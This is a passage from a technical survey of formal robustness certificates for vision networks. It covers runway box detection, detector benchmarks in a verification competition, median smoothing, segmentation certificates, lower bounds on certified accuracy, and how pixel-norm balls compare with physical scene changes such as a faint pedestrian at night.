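All these percentages are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that Cohen and colleagues counted 36 of the 40 images. The network and the radii are the same in every row, so the large differences come entirely from the proof method. The network may be more stable than even the best row shows.

The researchers also certified boxes against changes that depend on a single number. When they shifted every pixel by the same amount, they certified 94.4% of boxes for shifts of up to 0.004 and 66.7% for shifts of up to 0.008. These limits are ten times the noise radii. For contrast changes, the certified share fell from 82.5% at a setting of 0.01 to 38.1% at 0.03.

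Along one simulated approach, a brightness shift of 0.002 reduced the lower bound on the IoU to 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as instability at long range and suggest certified training or a separate safety net as a remedy. The bound alone doesn't prove that the network is unstable there.

### What a radius below one grey level can mean

Cohen and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values. If it is the usual 0 to 1, the three noise radii are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 grey levels. If it is 0 to 255, they are 255 times smaller.

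Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one grey level in some pixel. A ball with a radius of 0.2 grey levels around an 8-bit image therefore contains no other 8-bit image. If the network reads such images directly, an engineer learns no more about them from the certificate than from running the network once.

The certificate can still cover real differences if the network's input can contain fractions of a grey level. Suppose the software shrinks a frame by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and keeps the fractions. Raising three of the 16 pixels by one grey level then raises the average by about 0.19 grey levels, which is within the ball, while raising all 16 raises it by a full grey level, which is outside. A radius of 0.0008 also covers up to three of the finer steps of a sensor that records 12 bits per value. Small numerical differences between two versions of the resizing software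 could also fall within the ball.

### Two networks in sequence

The landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues flew in Florida uses two networks. The first network draws a box around the runway, software crops the image to that box, and the second finds the runway's four corners in the crop. Cohen and colleagues combined their own results for the box network with another team's results for a corner network, and took the smaller radius as the radius for the whole chain.

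For noise, every box could be certified at a radius of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the corner network reached 100% only at 10⁻⁸. The combined radius is therefore 10⁻⁸, which on a 0-to-1 scale is less than three millionths of a grey level. Software usually stores network inputs as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can't represent a change that small for any pixel brighter than an eighth of the full range, because the gap between neighbouring numbers there is larger than 10⁻⁸. The comparison gives no figures between 100% at 10⁻⁸ and 0% at 10⁻³, so many images may allow a much larger radius.

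Taking the smaller radius also leaves a gap in the proof. The corner network's certificates cover only changes to the pixels of a fixed crop, but under the box network's certificate, the box, and with it the crop, can move as long as the IoU stays at or above 0.5. Cohen and colleagues call this combination naive.

### Detectors in the verification competition

Verifiers can now handle detectors that output many candidate boxes, but only if the detectors are small. The annual competition includes a simplified version of YOLOv2, a widely used detector. It reads colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, divides each into a grid of 13 by 13 cells, and outputs five candidate boxes per cell, or 845 per image. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and trained it to resist attacks.

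Ladner and colleagues describe the property as requiring a verifier to prove that, under any allowed change to the image, at least one candidate still identifies the original object with confidence above a set threshold. The table gives the number of proofs out of 72 cases in each year.

| Verifier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 66 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 64 |
| Vibecheck | did not compete | 64 |
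| PyRAT | 40 | 50 |

No verifier found a counterexample in either year. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier without branch and bound, proved only 8 cases in 2026, so most cases need more than a single pass of linear bounds. Kaulen and colleagues list 71 proofs by the verifier NNV in 2025, but NNV includes a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and 19 of its 190 proofs on an image-classification benchmark that year failed when the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance.

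The benchmark's description gives no radius, so the results don't show how large a change the detector can withstand. The images are also tiny, with 8,112 values each, less than a seven-hundredth of the number in a full colour camera frame.

Another benchmark, CCTSDB, uses a traffic-sign detector with about 100,000 parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each proved 11 of the 39 cases and found counterexamples for the other 28. Four verifiers reached the same totals in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list only two effective inputs for this benchmark and don't describe the property being verified, so the allowed changes probably depend on two numbers rather than on every pixel value. The 28 counterexamples are evidence that the detector fails under those changes, but they are only weak evidence of how it behaves in a pixel ball.

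*LipSSD* (2026) describes existing methods for formally proving robustness as not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. The paper presents a detector whose layers have bounded Lipschitz constants, but tests it with attacks and does not certify its boxes.

### Median smoothing

Randomized smoothing can handle larger detectors because it uses only the network's outputs. In 2020 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues adapted it to detection as median smoothing. According to *LipSSD*, median smoothing guarantees box coordinates and object classes for perturbations within an L2 ball.

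To see how it works, consider the left edge of one box. The software runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and returns the median position of that edge. For any position c, each copy gives a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether the edge lies to the left of c. The formula for smoothed classifiers therefore applies. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance d, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original positions:

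Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ).

For a change of half a standard deviation of the noise, the bounds on the median are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If 31% of the noisy copies put the left edge at or below pixel 98 and 69% put it at or below pixel 103, the median stays between 98 and 103 under every change of that size. In practice the software widens this range slightly because it has only a sample of noisy copies. It can bound the other three sides the same way and use the four ranges to calculate the worst-case IoU.

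The median suits this purpose better than the mean because a few noisy copies with badly misplaced boxes can shift the mean a long way but hardly affect the median. Non-maximum suppression causes no special difficulty for the proof, because the software can treat the whole detector, including that step, as one function.

Each noisy copy of the image produces its own list of boxes, and the lists may differ in length, so the software needs a fixed rule for matching boxes between them. If the noise often changes which box comes first, the percentiles spread apart and the guarantee weakens.

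### Labelling every pixel

A segmentation network produces more than a million labels for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculate a lower limit on the share of pixels that keep their correct label. Requiring every label to stay the same would be too strict, because a few pixels on the edge of a pavement can change without consequence.

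The network has a limited Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 1, an image change of L2 size ε moves the full list of scores, for all pixels together, by at most ε. To change one pixel's label, an attacker must move that pixel's scores by at least its margin divided by √2, because moving the scores by some distance can close the gap between two of them by at most √2 times that distance. The squared distances for all pixels sum to at most ε². The software therefore adds up the squared minimum distances, starting with the smallest, and counts how many fit within ε² to find at most how many labels an attacker could change.

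Suppose five pixels have robustness radii of 0, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.20, where 0 marks a pixel that the network already gets wrong. With ε = 0.1, the squared radii of the pixels whose labels an attacker changes can total at most ε² = 0.01. Changing the pixels with radii 0.06 and 0.07 uses 0.0036 + 0.0049 = 0.0085, and adding the next would bring the total to 0.0149. The attacker can therefore change at most two correct labels, so the certified pixel accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. Checking each pixel separately would certify only 20%, because three of the correctly labeled pixels have radii below 0.1.

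Massena and colleagues compared their network with randomized smoothing on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from a car's viewpoint:

| Method | L2 radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.1 | 81.80% | 0.1 seconds |
| Smoothing, 80 runs | 0.1 | 83.13% | 62 seconds |
| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 77.34% | 0.1 seconds |
| Smoothing, 120 runs | 0.17 | 84.84% | 63 seconds |

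The Lipschitz results cover the whole test set, while the smoothing results cover only 100 images. With 60 runs per image, smoothing certified just 53% at the smaller radius and 39% at the larger one. The Lipschitz network is the only one in this comparison fast enough for a moving car. To get that speed, Massena and colleagues had to leave out attention, which many newer vision networks use, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

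The radii are very small for images of this size. Spread evenly over the 3,145,728 values, a change of 0.1 moves each value by 0.014 grey levels, and a change of 0.17 moves each by 0.024. Unlike the ball in the runway study, these balls contain other 8-bit images. Up to 650 values can each change by one grey level at radius 0.1, and up to 1,879 can at 0.17. But noise that changes one value in a thousand by one grey level alters about 3,146 values, which puts the image outside both balls.

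Certified pixel accuracy also doesn't show which pixels are covered by the guarantee. At 81.80%, about 191,000 pixels in an average image have no guarantee. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers at most 1,000 pixels, so the network could miss the whole pedestrian without violating the certificate.

The same method can bound the share of one object's pixels that the network misses. Massena and colleagues applied it to polyps in images from inside the bowel. They could guarantee that the network misses at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels at a radius of 0.1, and at most 87.1% at 0.3. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the street-scene test, which used a different network and different images, but they suggest that a useful guarantee is much harder to obtain for a single object than for the whole picture.

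The calculation can also use the network's predicted labels in place of the true ones. It then gives an upper bound on how many of those labels could change. A car could compute this bound for each frame on the road, where no true labels exist.

### Errors that these certificates allow

Each property excludes some errors and leaves others open:

| Property | Errors that can still occur |
|---|---|
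| The most confident box keeps an IoU of at least t with the true box | A missed second object, a phantom object elsewhere, a wrong class |
| At least one YOLO candidate still identifies the object | Other objects missed, phantom objects, loss of the correct box in non-maximum suppression |
| Each coordinate of a smoothed box stays within a range | Objects that the smoothed detector already misses, phantom objects that it already reports |
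| At least a given share of pixels keep the correct label | Loss of an entire small object, a patch of road that the network labels as an obstacle |

Even for the one object it covers, an IoU threshold can permit a dangerous error. A predicted box with the right width but half the true height has an IoU of 0.5, so a certificate at t = 0.5 allows it. A system that estimates distance from the height of the box will then place the object at twice its true distance.

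A stronger property could rule out both missed and phantom objects. It would require at least one well-placed candidate for every true object to stay above the confidence threshold, and every candidate that overlaps no true object to stay below it. In the small YOLO network, a verifier would have to prove this for all 845 candidates at once, and a single stray candidate that might cross the threshold would prevent certification. The proof would also have to cover non-maximum suppression, which Cohen and colleagues left to future work.

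## The argument that certificates bound sensitivity near the data

Certified radii are small, and the certified properties still allow many errors, so engineers may reasonably ask whether the proofs are worth the effort. Mangal and colleagues raise the same doubt about machine learning in general. They concede that developers deploy networks despite adversarial examples and that few use certified defences, but still conclude that the proofs have practical value.

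### The case for pixel-norm proofs

Mangal and colleagues treat robustness in a pixel ball as a minimal requirement for using a network where security or safety is at stake. Failing it is a reason to keep a network out of a vehicle, though meeting it does not make the network safe. The traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition fail it in most of their cases.

Norms measure visual similarity poorly, but Mangal and colleagues see no better measure that a verifier could use. A second network could assess whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and any proof that relied on the second network would be unsound. They add that methods for pixel balls can be adapted to other changes. To cover rotated images, for example, researchers place the ball around the rotation angle instead of the pixel values.

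The minimal requirement makes more sense against attackers than against random noise. In the weighted-sum model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker shifts n pixel values slightly so that every shift pushes the score the same way. If noise shifts each value up or down by the same amount at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical effect is smaller by a factor of about √n. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the attacker's effect is about 388 times as large as the typical effect of noise. A network can therefore have adversarial examples close to an image even if random noise almost never produces one.

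This weakens a common argument for certificates, that they protect against sensor noise. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives such noise as one reason why local robustness matters. A certificate does cover any noise that stays within the ball, but a network without one may still handle noise well. Noise can also fall outside the ball. Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level in each of the 150,528 values has an L2 size of about 1.52, slightly more than the smaller of the two HyCAS radii. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) links worst-case robustness to security. For safety, Zhao recommends estimating the probability that random perturbations change the answer and keeping it below an acceptable level.

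Against a deliberate attacker, a proof has a clearer advantage. Mangal and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new defence meets a stronger attack, and a certificate ends that cycle for perturbations inside the ball. They acknowledge the objection that the attacker assumed in these proofs is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change some pixels by far more than ε, and too strong because adjusting every pixel requires control over the data that enters the network.

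Mangal and colleagues also argue that a network can rely on sensible features only if it is robust. In their thought experiment, two networks distinguish cats from dogs. One bases its answer on the animal, while the other labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. An adversarial change is meaningless to a person but changes the network's answer, so a network with adversarial examples must, like the second one, be relying on something irrelevant.

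A certificate shows that no pattern smaller than ε can change the classifier's output on one image. It can't rule out that adding an object such as a tennis ball would change the output, because the ball alters many pixels by much more than ε. A classifier that recognised stop signs by the poles beneath them could have a certificate for every photograph in its test set.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

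Each certificate concerns one image, but Mangal and colleagues also prove what many certificates establish about a classifier's overall accuracy. Let F*(x) be the true label of image x, and let D be the distribution from which unaltered images come. An adversary may add any change δ of size up to ε to each image, and may choose it separately for each one. The theorem states that

accuracy on the altered images ≥ certified accuracy on D,

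where certified accuracy on D is the probability that the network is both correct and certified on a random image from D. The proof has four steps:

1. On an altered image, the network is correct if F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ).
2. The theorem assumes that the true label is constant in the ball around x, so F*(x + δ) = F*(x). The network is therefore correct if F(x + δ) = F*(x).
3. No adversary can do more damage than the worst change in each ball. Accuracy is therefore at least the share of images for which F(x + δ) = F*(x) for every δ of size up to ε.
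4. If the network is correct and certified at x, then F(x + δ) = F(x) = F*(x) throughout the ball. Every such image counts towards the share in step 3, so that share is at least the certified accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. If two of them were closer, the image halfway between them would lie in both of their balls and would need two labels, so the label could not be constant in every ball.

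The remaining assumption is that the images a vehicle receives, before anyone alters them, come from the same distribution D as the test images. Certified accuracy on photographs taken in clear weather is a lower bound on accuracy under attack for clear-weather photographs. It gives no bound on accuracy for images taken in fog, even if nobody attacks them.

Engineers can measure certified accuracy only on a finite test set. Mangal and colleagues point to standard results such as Hoeffding's inequality to relate that measurement to the true value. For n independent random images, the true value is, with probability of at least 1 − α, no lower than the measured one minus

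√(ln(1/α) / 2n).

Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2 grey levels on 10,000 test images. With α = 0.05, the correction is √(3.00/20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, so we can be 95% confident that the true certified accuracy is at least 64.8%. For 36 images, the number the runway study appears to have used, the correction would be about 20 percentage points.

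The formula also requires independent images. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive show much the same scenes, so they provide far less evidence than ten thousand frames from separate drives. The result applies only to the network the engineers tested. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that certified robustness varies greatly with the random seed, so engineers who retrain a network need to certify it again.

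### How far apart differently labelled images lie

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested the separation assumption on four image datasets. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measured in the L∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to grey levels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

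| Images | Usual radius ε | Separation required (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25.5 | 51 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 16 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 2.6 | 46 | 57 |

All four collections meet the requirement once a few faulty images are set aside. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. *OCCAM* (2024) found no conflicts in CIFAR-10 and a frequency of 8 in 40,000 for ImageNet. Such exceptions weaken the theorem only slightly. If the true label is not constant around a share q of images, the lower bound falls by at most q, which would be 0.02 percentage points at the ImageNet rate.

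Yang and colleagues point out that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, although such pairs must be rare if none appear among tens of thousands of images. The bigger uncertainty is whether road scenes resemble these collections, most of which show one prominent object per picture. A distant speed-limit sign may cover so few pixels that a small change turns one number into another, which would change the true label inside the ball.

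Separation also means that robustness need not reduce accuracy, as Yang and colleagues prove, although some researchers believe that it inevitably does. Suppose that all classes are at least 2r apart and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct.

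This classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but building it would require knowing every image that belongs to each class, so the proof shows only that a good classifier exists. Mangal and colleagues also cite a result by their co-author Klas Leino that some such function can be certified exactly with a simple Lipschitz bound. They take this as a reason to keep improving Lipschitz networks. Current training methods remain far from that ideal, as Kaulen's CIFAR-10 results show.

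### Whether new images fall inside certified balls

If new camera images often fell inside the certified balls around test images, a large set of certificates could cover them directly. The distances between differently labelled images do not show whether this happens, because a new image may also be far from images of its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes this possibility and notes that an image can even be closer to another class than to its own.

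Video gives a more direct test, since neighbouring frames are among the most similar images a camera produces. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured 10,000 pairs of YouTube frames taken 66 milliseconds apart. The mean L∞ distance was 213 grey levels, with a standard deviation of 49. Only 1.6% of the pairs were within 16 grey levels of each other, a distance twice the largest radius in Kaulen's CIFAR-10 tests.

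L2 balls do little better. The L2 distance between two images is never smaller than their L∞ distance, so a pair that differs by 213 grey levels in L∞ is at least 213/255, or 0.84, apart in L2. That is almost six times the smaller LipNeXt radius of 36/255, and the distance is greater if the images differ in more than one value.

These were general video clips, and a camera in a vehicle may produce different distances. But its view also changes quickly, because a car at 100 km/h travels 1.8 metres in 66 milliseconds. A certificate for one frame will therefore rarely cover the next, let alone a frame from another day.

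The theorem still holds despite this finding because it does not require new images to fall inside the balls around the test images. The test images serve only as a random sample from D. If 65% of images from D are correctly classified and certified, a new image from D has a 65% chance of being correctly classified and robust within its own ball. The certificates therefore bound sensitivity near typical images, and the evidence for that bound is statistical.

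Whether robustness in the ball helps with ordinary changes from frame to frame is a separate question. Gu and colleagues studied pairs of neighbouring frames in which a network classified one correctly and the other wrongly. Fewer than 0.01% of these pairs were within 16 grey levels of each other, so certificates at that radius would have ruled out almost none of the errors.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, also examined whether training against pixel attacks helps indirectly. They collected sets of video frames taken within about 0.3 seconds of each other, had people discard frames that looked noticeably different, and scored each network on its worst frame in each set. On one of their two collections, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 52.5%, while a different network, trained to resist L∞ attacks, fell from 54.3% to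 40.8%. The second network lost slightly less accuracy but was less accurate on both measures. Its advantage over networks of similar initial accuracy was about 3 points. These results count against any strong claim that pixel robustness carries over to natural changes, although neither network was certified.

### Certificates computed at run time

Engineers who certify a labelled test image know whether the classifier's answer is correct, but the vehicle's camera will almost certainly never capture that image or any other in its ball. The vehicle can instead try to certify each frame it receives. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that returns its answer if certification succeeds and abstains if it fails.

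A certificate proves that no attack within its radius can change the network's answer. If an attacker changes a frame by at most ε before it reaches the network, the original frame lies in the ball of radius ε around the altered one. If the altered frame has a certificate of radius ε, the network gives both frames the same answer, so the attack fails. The argument doesn't depend on a test set or on any assumption about where the images come from.

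A certified answer may still be wrong. True labels are not available on the road, so *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) stipulates that certification must not depend on them. In the earlier example of 100 photographed signs, a classifier with a run-time check would classify the 60 certified signs, 2 of them wrongly, and abstain on the other 40. It would avoid 3 of its 5 errors but withhold 37 correct answers.

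Whether real networks make fewer errors on certified images is an empirical question. Mangal and colleagues cite 2022 work by Radu Calinescu and others in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. Mangal and colleagues suggest that this could make the whole system safer. Engineers can check their own network by counting how often its certified answers are wrong on a labelled test set. That error rate applies on the road only if the images there come from the same distribution as the test set.

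Abstaining also gives attackers an opportunity. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), Mangal and colleagues warn that someone can alter images so that the check fails, which makes the network less useful without ever causing a wrong answer. Such an attacker could stop a vehicle that brakes or hands control to a person whenever a certificate is missing.

### From local robustness to a failure rate

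Safety engineers usually want to know how often a component will fail in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, tried to calculate this from local robustness. They divide the set of possible images into small cells and estimate two quantities for each cell i: the probability Op_i that the next image falls in it, and the probability λ_i that the network misclassifies an image from it. The overall probability of a misclassification is then

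λ = Σ Op_i × λ_i.

The probabilities Op_i form the operational profile, a software engineering term for how often a program receives each kind of input. Suppose that 90% of images fall in one cell, where the network misclassifies 1%, and 10% fall in another, where it misclassifies 20%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, whereas an unweighted average of the two rates would be 10.5%.

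The method rests on six assumptions:

- The estimates of all the λ_i and Op_i are independent of one another.
- The existing data are sufficient to estimate how far apart differently labelled images lie.
- The data are a random sample from the operational profile.
- All images in a sufficiently small cell have the same true label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Images are spread evenly within each cell.

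The assumption about random guessing matters because most cells contain no labelled image. Zhao and colleagues give each of these cells the label that the network returns most often for random images in it. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts the network as right throughout. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such cells exist, and suggest that people would then have to label images from them.

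They first applied the method to points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells and examined completely. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, so they could not examine the whole space of images. Instead, they trained a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and examined only the cells with the highest estimated probability.

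| Data | Error on ordinary test data | Average error over cells, unweighted | Error weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For CIFAR-10, the estimated failure rate is almost three times the ordinary test error because the method also counts errors on randomly altered versions of the images. The size of those alterations depends on the measured distance between classes, and half the smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 is about 27 grey levels. A camera with much weaker noise could produce fewer errors. Zhao and colleagues gave no confidence bounds for either dataset. The CIFAR-10 estimate took 6.74 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours for its 23,000 cells.

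All of these figures come from random sampling, not proofs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that verifiers could replace the sampling, and that when a proved region is smaller than its cell, the share of the cell it covers could serve as a conservative estimate. That estimate would count everything outside the proved region as an error, which is far too pessimistic for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ ball with 99% of the cell's radius fills only 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cell's volume, or about four parts in a hundred trillion. A certificate would therefore help only if it covered the entire cell.

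*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) extends the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign, and compares ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attacks. This training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate. But it reduced the traffic-sign detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. According to the study, a loss that large can make the network less reliable overall.

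In a 2025 review of this research, Zhao wrote that rigorously deriving a whole system's reliability from such estimates was still an open problem. Zhao also noted that probabilistic robustness lacked a common benchmark; *PRBench* (2025) has since provided one.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a simpler calculation for regulators. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to cover. A program called gRoMA would then draw random images from one category, estimate the probability that a random change to each image causes an error, and average these probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality would bound the sampling error. The estimates for single inputs were within 1% of the true values on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where exact counting is possible.

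Those estimates assume that the network's highest score for a wrong class follows a bell curve, after a mathematical transformation if necessary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for every kind of input. The average also includes only images that the network classifies correctly before any change, so a braking system that overlooks one pedestrian in twenty could receive an excellent score unless the regulator counts those misses separately.

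## Pixel distance compared with change in the scene

A certificate is useful for safety only if all the images in the ball show the same scene in every respect that matters to the vehicle. Small balls usually meet this condition, but many harmless changes to a camera image fall far outside any ball that researchers have certified.

### Physical changes in pixel norms

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A change that moves n of them by the same amount c has an L∞ size of c and an L2 size of c·√n. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 has an L2 size of 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8. A pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 high covers 160 pixels, or 480 values. If the pedestrian differs from the background by 0.3 in every value, painting the background over them has an L2 size of 0.3 × √480, or 6.6.

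| Change to the image | L∞ size | L2 size | Does it matter to a driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 0.1 | 0.1 (25.5 grey levels) | 38.8 | No |
| Shift the picture by one pixel across a sharp edge | 0.8 (204 grey levels) | 20.7 | No |
| Put a sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a sign, changing each value by 0.5 | 0.5 (127.5 grey levels) | 8.7 | No |
| Erase a pedestrian in daylight, who differs from the background by 0.3 | 0.3 (76.5 grey levels) | 6.6 | Yes |
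| Add sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | about 0.05 (12 grey levels) | 3.9 | No |
| Erase a pedestrian at night, who differs from the background by 0.03 | 0.03 (7.65 grey levels) | 0.66 | Yes |

The second row assumes a picture with a single vertical edge from top to bottom, such as a dark building against a bright sky. A one-pixel sideways shift then changes one column of 224 pixels. A real photograph has many edges, so the distance is usually greater. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight shifts and rotations, which people hardly notice. In the noise row, the L∞ size is the largest of 150,528 random changes, typically about 4.6 standard deviations.

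In L2, brightening the image is almost six times as large a change as erasing the daytime pedestrian, so any L2 ball around the original image that includes the brightened version also includes the one with the pedestrian erased. In L∞, erasing the pedestrian is the larger of the two changes, as it should be, but the one-pixel shift is larger than either.

The ImageNet systems compared earlier, LipNeXt and HyCAS, have certificates at L2 radii of up to 2. A ball of radius 2 excludes every harmless change in the table but includes the removal of the pedestrian at night.

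### The pedestrian at night

Let image A show a dark road with the faint pedestrian from the last row, and let image B show the same road without them. No pixel value differs between the two by more than 0.03, and 8/255 is about 0.031, so each image lies in the L∞ ball of 8 grey levels around the other. Suppose a network answers the question "Is anyone on the road?" and a verifier certifies its answer on A at that radius. The certificate then guarantees the same answer on B. The correct answers are yes for A and no for B, so the network either misses the pedestrian or reports one on an empty road. The same follows if the verifier certifies the answer on B instead.

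The pedestrian is faint, but the image contains enough information to find them. All 480 values differ from the background in the same direction, by 0.03. If each value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average over the figure has a standard error of 0.01/√480, or about 0.000456. The difference is about 66 times that. A real network has to estimate the background, and night images can be noisier, but a factor of 66 leaves a large margin for both sources of error.

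Certified accuracy can rank a worse network above a better one on such a pair. A network that classifies both images correctly gives them different labels, so it cannot be certified at 8 grey levels on either, and it scores 0 out of 2. A network that always outputs "no" is certified on both but correct only on B, so it scores 1 out of 2.

A network can be correct and certified on both images at the same radius only if the balls of that radius around them do not overlap. The radius must be less than 0.015 (3.8 grey levels) for L∞ and less than 0.33 for L2. Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 2 grey levels are within the L∞ limit, and LipNeXt's smaller radius of 36/255 is within the L2 limit. The ImageNet radii of 1, 1.5 and 2 exceed the L2 limit.

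Mangal and colleagues proved their lower bound on the assumption that the true label is constant throughout the ball. The example also violates this assumption around A at a radius of 8 grey levels, whether or not the camera ever records B.

### Excessive invariance

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied excessive invariance, in which a network's prediction stays the same when it should change. They call an altered input an invariance adversarial example if the alteration changes the true label but not the network's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

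They show why no radius solves the problem. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true label, and suppose that some harmless change is larger than ε*. A certificate with a radius below ε* does not cover the harmless change, so the network may still get it wrong. A certificate with a radius of ε* or more guarantees the same answer for an image whose true label is different.

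The researchers tested this on MNIST digits. For each of 100 digits, software searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed L∞ limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

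| L∞ limit | Successful changes by software | Successful changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (76.5 grey levels) | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 (102 grey levels) | 37% | 88% |

They then gave the digits altered by up to 0.4 to a network with a published certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. On the 100 digits that software had altered, the network returned the original label for 96%, but its labels matched the people's for only 63%. On the handmade set, its labels matched theirs for 12%. The proofs were valid, but it was a mistake to read 87% as accuracy under attack, because many of the attacked images no longer showed the original digit.

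Training for robustness made the fault worse. Among the digits that software had successfully changed within the limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. Even networks trained to resist only changes smaller than 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in the dataset but not in general. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains one after changes of up to 0.4. A network can rely on such features and still score well on the test set, because the test set contains no digits altered in this way. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

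A radius of 102 grey levels is far larger than any certified L∞ radius for photographs described earlier, so the MNIST figures do not apply directly to cameras. The problem can also arise at smaller radii when the object is small, because hiding it requires only a small L2 change, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. The table gives the largest difference in grey levels between a pedestrian and the background at which an L2 ball still includes the image without the pedestrian.

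| Pedestrian, in pixels | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 40 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 8 × 20 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 23 |
| 4 × 10 | 3.3 | 23 | 47 |

A certificate of radius 2 can guarantee that a network ignores a small, distant pedestrian who differs from the road by 47 grey levels, almost a fifth of the way from black to white.

Photographs also provide some evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness, using an L∞ radius of 8 grey levels, and fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the altered images. Based on these labels, the researchers judged 727 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of the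 invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed which object the image showed.

Those 39% amount to about 2.8% of the test set. Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes within 54 grey levels of each other, but a smaller change to an image can evidently still alter its correct label. The percentage is a rough estimate because Bartoldson and colleagues had only three human raters, all from their own team. It suggests that 8 grey levels is already slightly too large a radius for small photographs.

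### Causes that fit in a small ball

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, sort image changes by whether a pixel ball can represent them. They put noise, hue and brightness inside the ball, and rotation, a new viewpoint, lens flare and snow outside it. The amounts that fit are small:

- Independent sensor noise mostly stays within an L∞ ball of 2 grey levels if its standard deviation is below about 0.4 grey levels. For a ball of 8 grey levels, the limit is about 1.7.
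- Exposure drift, which multiplies every value by the same factor, fits in a ball of 2 grey levels up to 0.8% and in a ball of 8 up to 3.1%.
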